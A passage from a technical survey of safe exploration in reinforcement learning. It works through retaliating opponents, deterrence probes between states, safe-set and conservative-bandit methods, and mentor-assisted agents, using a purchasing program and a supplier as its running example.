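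$$Q(a,b) = \sum_{a'} \Pr(a' \mid b)\,\big[\,r(a,a') + \gamma V(b')\,\big],$$

where *a′* is the other player's move, *r* is the learner's payoff and *b′* is what the learner will believe after seeing *a′*. The beliefs include the relevant history of play, so *V(b′)* reflects both what the move has revealed and how the other player will respond to it later. The learner needs no exploration bonus. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point with a small example in which the information is worth exactly 1/6, a figure that comes out of the planning equation without anyone adding it by hand.

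Chalkiadakis and Boutilier complained that optimistic exploration pursues the best outcome "at all costs", and tested this in a game where two partners always receive the same payoff. Each chooses one of three actions. They get 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty. All other combinations yield 0. Optimistic learners assume their partner will choose the action needed to get 10, and keep trying for it.

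With a penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, three optimistic methods reached a payoff of 10 in nearly all of their 30 runs. Two Bayesian methods reached it in only 25 and 14 runs, but collected clearly more discounted reward because they incurred fewer penalties. When the penalty was 100 and the Bayesian learners started with good information about the rewards, they ended up on the middle action in 22 and 23 of 30 runs, and still earned much more than the methods they were compared with. A standard learning method with no special exploration rule also beat the optimistic methods in both tests with the smaller penalty, and it beat one of the Bayesian methods when the discount factor was 0.75.

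These results support counting the losses incurred before reaching a good outcome, but they don't test retaliation. The partners had identical interests, so neither had a reason to punish the other. The Bayesian learners also predicted their partner's next move from how often it had made each move before. That model is too simple to represent grim trigger, although the general formula allows for an opponent that reacts to the learner's earlier moves.

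### An agent that stops exploring

A learner that weighs each probe can reach a point where no further probe is worth making. Cohen and colleagues give an example based on AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that plans over all computable environments. They simplify it to a choice between two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving one from the beginning, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting times. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

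Never exploring is worth 0.5. Trying the second action in the very first step, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so the agent should explore at the start. Suppose it also tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting time up to that step and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

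$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never explores again. By the same formula, a failed try at step 9 would already have been enough.

If the second action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on, and it will never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying the second action to rule out that possibility. The Bayesian agent accepts a 1 in 103 chance of being wrong because it expects to lose more reward than it gains from further tries. Here, a failed try loses only half a point. Where a failed try might end a relationship, the same reasoning can justify stopping much sooner, or never trying at all.

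### How states test commitments

Governments probe each other deliberately. A state often doesn't know whether a rival would fight for an ally or a disputed island, and the rival may have left this vague on purpose. Alexander George and Richard Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974) examines eleven cases in which American deterrence failed, and Levy's *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (2008) reviews their findings.

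How a challenger proceeded depended on how it judged the defender's commitment. If it thought the commitment was weak, it took what it wanted. If the commitment was clear but the challenger saw a way to wear it down, it applied gradual pressure, as the Soviet Union did when it blockaded Berlin in 1948. If the commitment was ambiguous, the challenger could use a limited, reversible probe, creating a small crisis it could control to force the defender to reveal how committed it was. Levy's examples of such probes are China's actions in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a probe is worth most to a player who is unsure of the answer and would act differently depending on it.

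George and Smoke also found that challengers nearly always satisfied themselves beforehand that they could calculate and control the risk. They suggested that a risk one can't calculate deters more than a risk one has calculated to be high. Levy connects this with experiments in which people prefer betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones. The 0.53 threshold, however, is the same for known and unknown odds, so a learner that puts *p* at 0.5 defects whether it has studied the records of a hundred similar suppliers or has no idea what *p* is.

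George and Smoke selected these cases because deterrence failed in them, so the cases are limited evidence about whether probing is worth the risk. They show how challengers probed, but not how many considered a probe and decided against it, or how often a firm response ended a probe early.

Later research concentrates on the fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without asking and leaves the rival to decide whether to fight over it. *Salami Tactics* (2021) models a series of such moves. The state acts if the gains it expects, now and later, exceed the expected losses, including punishment. The rival accepts the loss if it would lose more by retaliating than it could save in influence. The tactic is therefore most attractive when the state loses little by moving, the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, and the rival has little fear of further demands. Altman (2015), in *Red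 lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted places where the line was unclear, such as ambiguous borders or islands between two countries. States were more likely to gain territory in such places without provoking a war. Still, according to Colas in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, these moves frequently lead to armed conflict.

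A land grab and a probe both start small, but they call for opposite designs. *Salami Tactics* advises a state that wants to keep its gain to leave the rival no realistic way of restoring the old situation. A state that mainly wants information should be able to withdraw once it has its answer. A purchasing program that delays one payment to see how a supplier reacts can still pay the next day, but if it cancels a contract, it can't count on getting the contract back.

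### Making a probe informative and cheap

A smaller probe risks less but usually reveals less. Suppose the program thinks there is a 60% chance that its supplier is unforgiving, and considers paying one day late. A tolerant supplier would ignore this, and an unforgiving one would have only a 10% chance of reacting. If nothing happens, the program should lower its estimate from 60% to about 57%, which still isn't low enough to justify a serious defection. After ten such delays without a reaction, the estimate is down to 34%, if the supplier's reactions are independent. But over ten delays, an unforgiving supplier would have a 65% chance of reacting at least once. A series of small probes can therefore carry much of the risk of a large one, unless the supplier's reaction to a small offence is also small.

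The best probe therefore draws different responses from different opponents but a severe response from none. Such a probe is hard to design because the learner needs to know in advance how severely each opponent responds to small offences. War on the Rocks describes North Korea's small-scale violence as a recurring probe of this type, calibrated to stay below the level at which the United States and South Korea would retaliate. That calibration requires knowing roughly where the level is.

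Disguise can also make a probe less risky. *Salami Tactics* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that one can test a commitment by trespassing and then pretending it was an accident if one meets resistance. This gives the other side a reason not to retaliate, but it also weakens the evidence. If a supplier accepts a bank error as the explanation for a late payment, the program learns how the supplier treats errors but not how it would treat a deliberate delay.

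The information is worth more if the learner can use it often. Suppose the program deals with ten suppliers that all follow the same policy, either grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, and that don't talk to each other. It can defect against one, wait two rounds, and defect against the other nine only if the first has not retaliated. It still risks 36 points, but the possible gain rises from 40 to about 365, so the probe is now worthwhile for any *p* below about 0.91. If the suppliers do talk, the program may lose its credit with all ten after a single defection.

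### Where the calculation can go wrong

All these results depend on the prior, the probabilities the learner starts with. Suppose 90% of suppliers never forgive, but the program starts by assuming that only half are like that. It will defect against each new supplier, expecting 62 points but getting 31.6 on average, when cooperation would have earned 60. Experience with many suppliers would correct the estimate, but only after the program had ruined a number of relationships.

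The learner may also fail to consider the opponent's actual strategy. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) describes a player who considers every strategy in which the opponent's chance of cooperating depends only on the current state of a shared resource and the player's last move. These include tit-for-tat and many variations on it, but not grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection. A learner limited to such strategies would assume that any opponent that reliably cooperates after cooperation will cooperate again as soon as the learner does. Against grim trigger, it would therefore expect to lose less than a point from a probe.

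Widening the list makes planning harder. A strategy that depends only on the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma specifies a response to each of four possible outcomes, so there are 16 such strategies, ignoring first moves and randomization. If strategies can depend on the last two rounds, there are 65,536, and with three rounds there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier call exact planning generally infeasible and use approximations. The slower of their two methods took half a millisecond per move in the repeated games, up to 25 times as long as the other. That is fast enough for a game with three actions per player, but the time grows with the number of possible moves, rewards and states.

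Approximations can also reintroduce the fault that the method was meant to correct. The faster method, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier adapted from Dearden and colleagues, adds a bonus to each action for what the learner would gain by knowing the action's true value. It assumes that the learner can still switch to its best alternative after finding out, but against grim trigger the learner has already lost that alternative by then. In the example with grim trigger and the unconditional cooperator, defecting at *p* = 0.6 is worth 54.4 and cooperating is worth 60. Defecting has a 40% chance of being worth 100, which is 40 more than cooperating, so its bonus is 16. The total of 70.4 exceeds 60, and the learner defects. Applied in this way, the faster method recommends defecting up to a *p* of about 0.69, well above the correct threshold of 0.53.

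Strategic opponents make the evidence unreliable. A supplier that would forgive a late payment may punish the first one for months to look unforgiving, and the program will take it for a harsher opponent than it is. The opponent may also be predicting what the program will do. In one experiment in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), two algorithms that each predicted the other would give way both ended up defecting. A learner that kept probabilities over several types of opponent inferred that its opponent would not give way, and conceded, which was the best result available to it. But an opponent that knows it is facing such a learner has a reason to appear unwilling to give way.

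A probe also reveals something about the prober. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that when there are several agents, concealing one's own type has a value that it doesn't have for a single agent exploring a machine. A supplier can't tell whether a late payment is an experiment, a sign of insolvency or the first of many. *Salami Tactics* warns that frequent, brazen moves make a rival more likely to suspect unlimited ambitions and to accept large sacrifices to stop them. The two sides may also judge the same risk differently. Levy recounts that before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders assumed the Soviet Union would consider it too risky to put missiles in Cuba, while Soviet leaders thought they could calculate and control the risk.

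Caution can also preserve a mistake indefinitely. Suppose the learner faces an unconditional cooperator but puts the probability of grim trigger at 0.6, so it keeps cooperating. Both types of opponent respond to cooperation the same way, so the probability stays at 0.6, and the learner gives up 40 points of discounted payoff that an optimistic learner would have found by the second round. To correct the error, it needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the supplier's dealings with other customers or the advice of a mentor who knows the supplier.

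## The view that exploration should stay within safe limits

A learner that compares expected payoffs will accept some chance of disaster if the possible gain is large enough. People who build robots often don't want to make that trade, so they let the learner explore freely inside fixed limits and forbid everything outside them. Some researchers require that the learner can probably return from wherever it goes, some certify states as safe before the learner enters them, and some cap how much worse it can do than a known baseline. In games, the usual limit is a guaranteed minimum payoff. These methods work well on terrain, machines and simple opponents, but an opponent that remembers can defeat each of them.

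### Exploring only where a way back is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel turn the idea of a forgivable mistake into a rule. The agent has a home state and a safety level δ, such as 0.98, and its owner may recall it at a random time. An exploration plan is δ-safe if, after the recall, some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ, given what the agent believes about its environment. The agent picks the δ-safe plan with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, so R-max and similar methods can be used under this constraint.

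Safety in this sense has to be judged for whole plans, because an action can be harmless once and ruinous when repeated, as with the partner that forgives one defection but not two. The agent also needs a single policy for getting back that is likely to work whichever environment is real. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a state counts as unsafe to enter because the agent knows that one of two routes leads back, but not which one. A purchasing program is in the same position if it knows that either an apology or a cash payment would win back an offended supplier, but not which.

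Deciding whether a δ-safe plan exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check, which rules out some safe plans but never allows an unsafe one. They tested it on a map of two square kilometres of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend steep slopes but not climb them. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

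| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No limit | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. In a landscape full of traps, limiting exploration can therefore help an agent explore more.

How the rule handles a supplier depends on what the program counts as a state. If the state records only invoices and stock, the program can return "home" after paying late by paying the next bill on time, so the rule permits any number of late payments, even though the supplier remembers them. If the state also records whether the supplier trusts the program, the program cannot return home after defecting against grim trigger. At a safety level of 0.98, the rule then forbids defecting once the probability of grim trigger exceeds about 2%. When the only other possible opponent was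 an unconditional cooperator, maximizing expected payoff ruled out defecting only above 53%. At a probability of 10%, the rule would forbid defecting even though it would be worth 92.4 on average, compared with 60 for cooperating.

However, the 2% limit applies to each plan rather than to the agent's lifetime. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm plans again after every step and takes the current state as its new home. An agent that takes fifty independent 2% risks has only a 36% chance of avoiding harm. Once the supplier has lost trust, the provoked state becomes home, and the rule no longer counts the lost trust as a loss.

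### Growing a safe set

Another line of research certifies states or settings as safe one by one. It began with SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 for problems such as tuning a machine without damaging it. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), SafeOpt counts a setting as safe if the lower end of its confidence interval is above a safety threshold. The algorithm tests only safe settings, choosing ones that might be best or whose results might enlarge the safe region.

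Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended this to agents that have to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a few states that it knows to be safe. It can certify a new state *s* if some state *s′* in the current safe set satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \geq h,$$

where *l(s′)* is the lower confidence limit on how safe *s′* is, *d(s,s′)* is the distance between the states and *h* is the threshold. *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. The agent must also be able to reach the new state from the safe set and return through safe states. Optimism enters when the agent chooses where to measure. It goes to a safe state where a favourable reading would certify new ones, and prefers the one it is least certain about.

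Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has certified everything that any method could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. On a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 iterations. A version that ignored the return condition got stuck, and random exploration attempted an unsafe move. The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but does not test the guarantee.

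*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) explains the appeal of combining optimism and pessimism in this way. Pessimism keeps the agent safe, and "no optimistic plan is bad, since we gain information either way". Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, made the approach much faster. Their agent first expands its safe set, then acts on optimistic reward estimates inside it. In a simulation with Mars data, it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and had one. Its final policy also earned more, with a mean reward of 0.98 against 0.57. (The paper reports 1,979 certified safe states against 674, but the map has only 1,600 cells, so these can't be counts of distinct cells.)

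*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the map of safe states with a cautious fallback policy, trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the agent adds the harm it has already caused to a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if it takes the action and then hands control to the fallback. If the total reaches a set limit, the fallback takes over. Otherwise the agent explores, with a bonus for situations its model predicts poorly. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the limit in every training episode. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to get past three tyres to a goal. Over five training runs, the car kept to the safety constraint throughout and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the fallback policy.

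Some methods are optimistic about harm as well as reward. The agent in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores using a favourable estimate of the harm each action would cause. When dealing with a supplier, such an agent would treat a provocation as tolerable until it had tried it.

Pessimism about safety is a better defence, but it assumes that similar actions have similar consequences, which is false when the opponent has a red line. Suppose the program rates its supplier's goodwill from 0 to 10, regards 5 or more as safe, and assumes that each day of delay in payment lowers goodwill by at most half a point. Paying on time has kept goodwill at 9, so the program certifies delays of up to eight days as safe. But the supplier doesn't mind delays of up to six days and cancels the contract on the seventh, so the certified delays of seven and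 eight days would end the relationship.

The program could avoid this by assuming that goodwill may fall by 9 points in a single day, but then it could not certify even a one-day delay as safe, so it would never explore. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that no agent without prior knowledge can guarantee safety if the consequences can jump. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid limit on the rate of change is difficult even for machines. Murali and colleagues cite the method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) as a possible way to weaken the smoothness assumptions, but it also needs an initial set of settings known to be safe.

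Unsafe options can also separate some safe options from others. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* points out that the full set of safe policies may be disconnected, so an agent that uses only safe policies can't discover all of them. For example, a supplier might cancel over a payment that is ten days late but accept a regular sixty-day cycle. A program that lengthens its delays one day at a time couldn't reach that cycle safely, because it would first have to try the ten-day delay.

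SafeMDP also never withdraws a safety certificate, because it keeps the tightest confidence interval it has had for each state. This makes sense for a hillside, but a supplier who accepts one late payment may not accept the tenth. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) allows safety to change over time as well as from place to place. This would help if the supplier became less patient over time regardless of what the program does. If the program's own conduct is making the supplier less patient, the model also has to include that conduct.

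### Never falling far below a baseline

A company may have no map of what is safe but know very well what its current practice earns. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its present revenue at any point. One arm of the bandit is the default, with an average reward of μ₀. After every round *t*, the learner's choices must satisfy

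$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \geq (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t,$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the arm it chose in round *s*, and α is the permitted shortfall, here 0.1. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the learner's budget. Each play of the default arm adds αμ₀ to it, and poor arms use it up.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the arm that an ordinary UCB learner would play, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget that would remain after playing it. It plays the arm if the estimate is not negative, and otherwise plays the default. Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint holds in every round with high probability. The additional regret is on the order of *KL*/(αμ₀), where *K* is the number of alternatives and *L* grows logarithmically with the length of the run. Halving the permitted shortfall, α, therefore doubles it.

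*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measured this trade-off for learners that offer two options in each round and see only which one wins. In one comparison over 10,000 rounds, the unconstrained learner had the lowest regret, but its performance started at 86% of the baseline and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The conservative version never fell below the baseline but had 2.69 times the unconstrained learner's regret. Always playing the baseline led to 2.47 times the conservative version's regret. Conservative learners can also delay exploration longer than necessary. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that earlier ones often play the baseline for a very long time before exploring.

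Against grim trigger, the budget only postpones the defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs divided by 5, cooperation as the default with a known value of 0.6, and α = 0.1, each round of cooperation adds 0.06 to the budget. An untried action might earn nothing, so Conservative UCB has to cooperate nine times before it can try one. It defects in round ten and earns 1.0, which brings its total to 6.4, above the required 5.4. The harm is permanent, because cooperating earns 0 from then on, but the learner's total doesn't fall short until round twelve, when the constraint requires 6.48.

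The algorithm doesn't detect the shortfall, because it credits every cooperative move with the 0.6 that cooperation used to earn. It keeps defecting about every tenth round and cooperating in between, earning nothing. Wu and colleagues also describe a version that estimates the default's value from experience, but it would lower its required total as cooperation earned less. Their extension to adversarial rewards doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets the other arms' rewards vary arbitrarily but assumes that the default's reward, which retaliation changes, stays fixed.

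Later variants measure the learner's shortfall differently. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) lets the owner set aside a fixed reserve that the learner may lose. Its guarantee concerns expected rewards, so an unlucky run can still fall below the limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires the learner to earn a set fraction of the baseline in every round. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same constraint to a network of cooperating agents.

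In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stricter constraint has a perverse effect. With the original payoffs, the baseline during mutual cooperation is 3 and the required minimum is 2.7. Defecting earns 5 that round, so the constraint permits it. During mutual defection, the baseline is 1 and the minimum is 0.9. Cooperating first earns 0 that round, so the constraint forbids it, even though it would restore cooperation with tit-for-tat.

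### Keeping a guaranteed payoff while exploiting the opponent

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who randomizes evenly breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. Exp3 would exploit such an opponent, but a clever opponent could make it lose an amount on the order of √*T* over *T* rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) proposed "safe opponent exploitation", in which the learner departs from the maximin strategy but still secures the value of the game. Their method needs opponents to make "gifts", which are roughly mistakes that give the learner winnings it can risk while still securing that value.

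Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm don't prove how much the learner will gain, and they present an algorithm with such a proof. In each round it mixes the maximin strategy with a learned strategy, which initially has a very small weight. Whenever estimates show the maximin strategy doing much worse than some alternative, the algorithm doubles the learned strategy's weight and restarts the learning. With losses between 0 and 1 per round, its expected total loss exceeds that of the maximin strategy by at most 1, however long the game lasts. Its regret against the best fixed strategy over *T* rounds is still only on the order of √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

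Keeping the risk low makes the algorithm slow to adopt the learned strategy. For 10,000 rounds of rock, paper, scissors, the paper's formula sets that strategy's initial weight at about 1/445. If the opponent always plays rock, the weight doubles roughly every 1,800 rounds and is only about 7% at the end. In a game of a million rounds, the algorithm would rely entirely on the learned strategy after about 230,000. For learners that choose several options at once, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) sets a looser limit, which lets the expected loss relative to a fixed baseline grow logarithmically.

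Müller and colleagues guarantee large gains only against opponents whose moves don't depend on what the learner did. Their theorem also requires the protected strategy to give every action some probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin strategy is always to defect, so a learner limited to that strategy's actions can never cooperate. Protecting a mostly cooperative strategy instead wouldn't help much against grim trigger. The guarantee uses external regret, which compares the learner with a hypothetical cooperator facing the same opponent moves, and once the punishment has begun, that cooperator earns almost nothing too.

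*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) addresses opponents that react. Its learner assumes that the opponent's next move depends on at most a known number of recent rounds. It treats the moves of those rounds as the state, looks for the shortest memory that predicts the opponent well, and runs R-max on the resulting MDP. It also checks its average payoff at intervals, and if the average is clearly below the maximin value, it plays the maximin strategy until it has made up the difference. Chakraborty and Stone added this check after publication because the original algorithm could settle on a wrong model and stay below the maximin value.

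The learner played a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which both opponents defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds. It identified the length of their memory after about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost optimally by round 16,000. A rival algorithm performed much worse because it first tried to visit all of the more than one billion possible ten-round histories.

Guaranteeing a minimum payoff leaves the same gap as R-max's guarantee and M-Qubed's cautious rule. A learner that has provoked grim trigger can still earn the maximin value of 1 per round by defecting, so it can permanently lose the opponent's cooperation in its first few moves without falling below the minimum for long.

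### Putting the opponent's memory into the state

The most direct fix is to include the relationship between the players in the state, as Chakraborty and Stone do. Their state records both the opponent's moves and the learner's, so one round of memory is enough to represent even grim trigger, which cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. The learner can then represent "provoked" as a state it cannot leave.

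The learner can still discover this only by entering, so Chakraborty and Stone exclude grim trigger by assumption and consider only opponents against whom early exploration can't rule out optimal play later. In *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (2013), they similarly assume that the starting state doesn't affect the long-run return. Without such assumptions, the learner also needs a rule that keeps it from entering just to find out.

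Moldovan and Abbeel's rule can do this because it allows the agent to be uncertain about where its actions lead. SafeMDP and the method of Murali and colleagues are harder to adapt, because both assume that the agent knows which state each action leads to and is uncertain only about how safe that state is. With a supplier, the main uncertainty is whether a late payment leads to the provoked state.

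A baseline or a minimum payoff becomes more useful if the learner applies it to the future as well as the past, as in the check that Wendl and colleagues use before each action. Suppose the harm in each round is the amount by which the payoff falls below 3, the fallback policy is to cooperate, and the budget for discounted harm is 5. If the learner defects once and then cooperates, the discounted harm is 2.85 against tit-for-tat and 57 against grim trigger. The check therefore permits one defection if tit-for-tat is the worst opponent that the learner considers plausible, but forbids it if grim trigger is still plausible. Their theorem assumes smooth dynamics, so it doesn't cover this game. Wendl and colleagues also train their agents in episodes with resets, whereas a business relationship is a single uninterrupted run, and they leave learning from such a run as an open problem.

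These repairs prevent the harm, but they also stop the learner from finding out whether the danger was real. A Mars rover can measure the slope near a crater's rim and learn something about the rim without crossing it. Cooperating doesn't show the learner how the other player would respond to a defection, so no safe move can enlarge its safe set. The set stays the same unless the learner gets information from another source, such as a written contract or a mentor.

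Some opponents give usable warnings. A supplier might send a reminder when a payment is three days late, charge a small fee after ten days, ask for cash after thirty, and cancel only after ninety. A program that watches these responses can lengthen its delays gradually, stop at the first fee, and restore good relations by paying. The methods in this section suit that supplier well because its reactions are gradual, visible and reversible at first, whereas grim trigger gives no warning before the punishment starts.

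## The view that a mentor should do the exploring

An agent that can't safely test how its supplier would react to a late payment can still ask someone who knows. Some researchers would therefore have the agent leave exploration to a mentor, a trusted person or system that it can ask to choose an action. A purchasing program could hand some orders to the company's experienced buyer, watch how the buyer and the supplier treat each other, and handle the other orders itself. The hard part is deciding when to ask, because the program must ask often enough to learn from the buyer but not so often that it saves no work.

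### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, then designed an agent called Mentee with a more modest aim: to do at least as well as its mentor. Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for each policy the mentor might be following. It updates the environment probabilities after every step, and the policy probabilities whenever the mentor has chosen the action. When Mentee chooses for itself, it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its current probabilities, with no bonus for novelty.

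How often it asks depends on how much it expects to learn, measured by how far its probabilities are likely to shift. Suppose a slot machine pays out with a completely unknown probability. Watching one play then yields about 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 plays, half of them winning, one more play yields about 0.007 bits. For a stint of *m* steps under the mentor, starting *k* steps ago, Mentee calculates

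$$q_{m,k} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\eta\,V_{m,k}}{m}\right),$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the information that it expected, at that starting point, to gain from the stint, and η sets how readily it asks. It averages these values over the *m* most recent starting points, and then over all lengths, giving length *m* a weight of 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)). The result is the probability that it hands over to the mentor in the current step. The formula considers stints of every length because some lessons take many steps to appear. It looks back *k* steps so that a stint that seemed worthwhile at the start has a good chance of running to its end.

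Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking goes to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, and every stint that teaches it something removes some of that uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot. They also prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once there is little left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy and its own would earn. If the mentor's policy were clearly better, Mentee would see this in its forecasts and switch. The result holds in any computable environment, provided the agent's effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor.

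They tested Mentee on the same ten-by-ten grid in which Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more on average than any of the three agents or its mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in only 6.7% of steps. Mentee had learned where the rewards were from the mentor's random moves, and went there by itself. The experiment shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. They didn't test a mentor that knew about only some of the traps.

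Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee's exploitation may be unsafe even if the mentor makes its exploration safe. Suppose Mentee considers only two kinds of supplier, and gives a probability of 0.4 to grim trigger and 0.6 to the unconditional cooperator. The mentor is a buyer who always pays on time. Both kinds of supplier respond to that the same way, so Mentee's probabilities don't change and it soon stops asking the mentor. It then calculates that defecting is worth 69.6 on average and cooperating 60, so it defects. If the supplier turns out to be grim trigger, the theorem still holds, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor would earn *from the present situation*. A buyer who kept paying a provoked supplier on time would get 0 per round, while Mentee gets 1.

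### Pessimism about anything unprecedented

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) change how the agent acts when it is on its own. Their agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across those models.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 97% to the unconditional cooperator and 3% to grim trigger. With β at 95%, the unconditional cooperator is enough on its own, so the agent defects. With β at 98%, the agent must also keep grim trigger on the list. It then values defecting at 24 and cooperating at 60, so it cooperates, even though defecting would be worth 97.7 on average.

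To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples a world model and a mentor model in proportion to their probabilities. It calculates what the modelled mentor would earn in that world, and hands over to the real mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also hands over whenever its worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

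The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The proof reverses the trick behind the "try everything" theorem, which imagines a world that hands out maximum rewards after some untried action. Cohen and Hutter imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the new event happens and gives no reward ever after. Nothing the agent observes beforehand can count against this world any more than against the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it on its list and avoids the event. The probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, is the first to cause the event is at most

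$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent initially gave to the imagined world. If that was one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β above 99.999%. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

A very pessimistic agent therefore almost certainly never does anything its mentor would never do. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing among the things the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

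Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it expects to gain little from an unfamiliar move and could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. A mentor also takes over at random times, for stretches that become rarer but longer. This is the first agent of its type with a guaranteed rate of learning. It does about as well as the best of its mentors would from the same point in all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, however, the schedule in their theorem still leaves a mentor in charge of about a third of the steps around step 1,000,000.

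None of these agents can run as defined. Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent reason about every computable environment, and Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models.

### Surviving every round

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid Bayesian reasoning and start from the objective. In most theories of learning, the agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, so a good average makes up for a few disasters. In their model, the agent tries to maximize the *product* of its payoffs, where the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has an excellent average payoff, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000.

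In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

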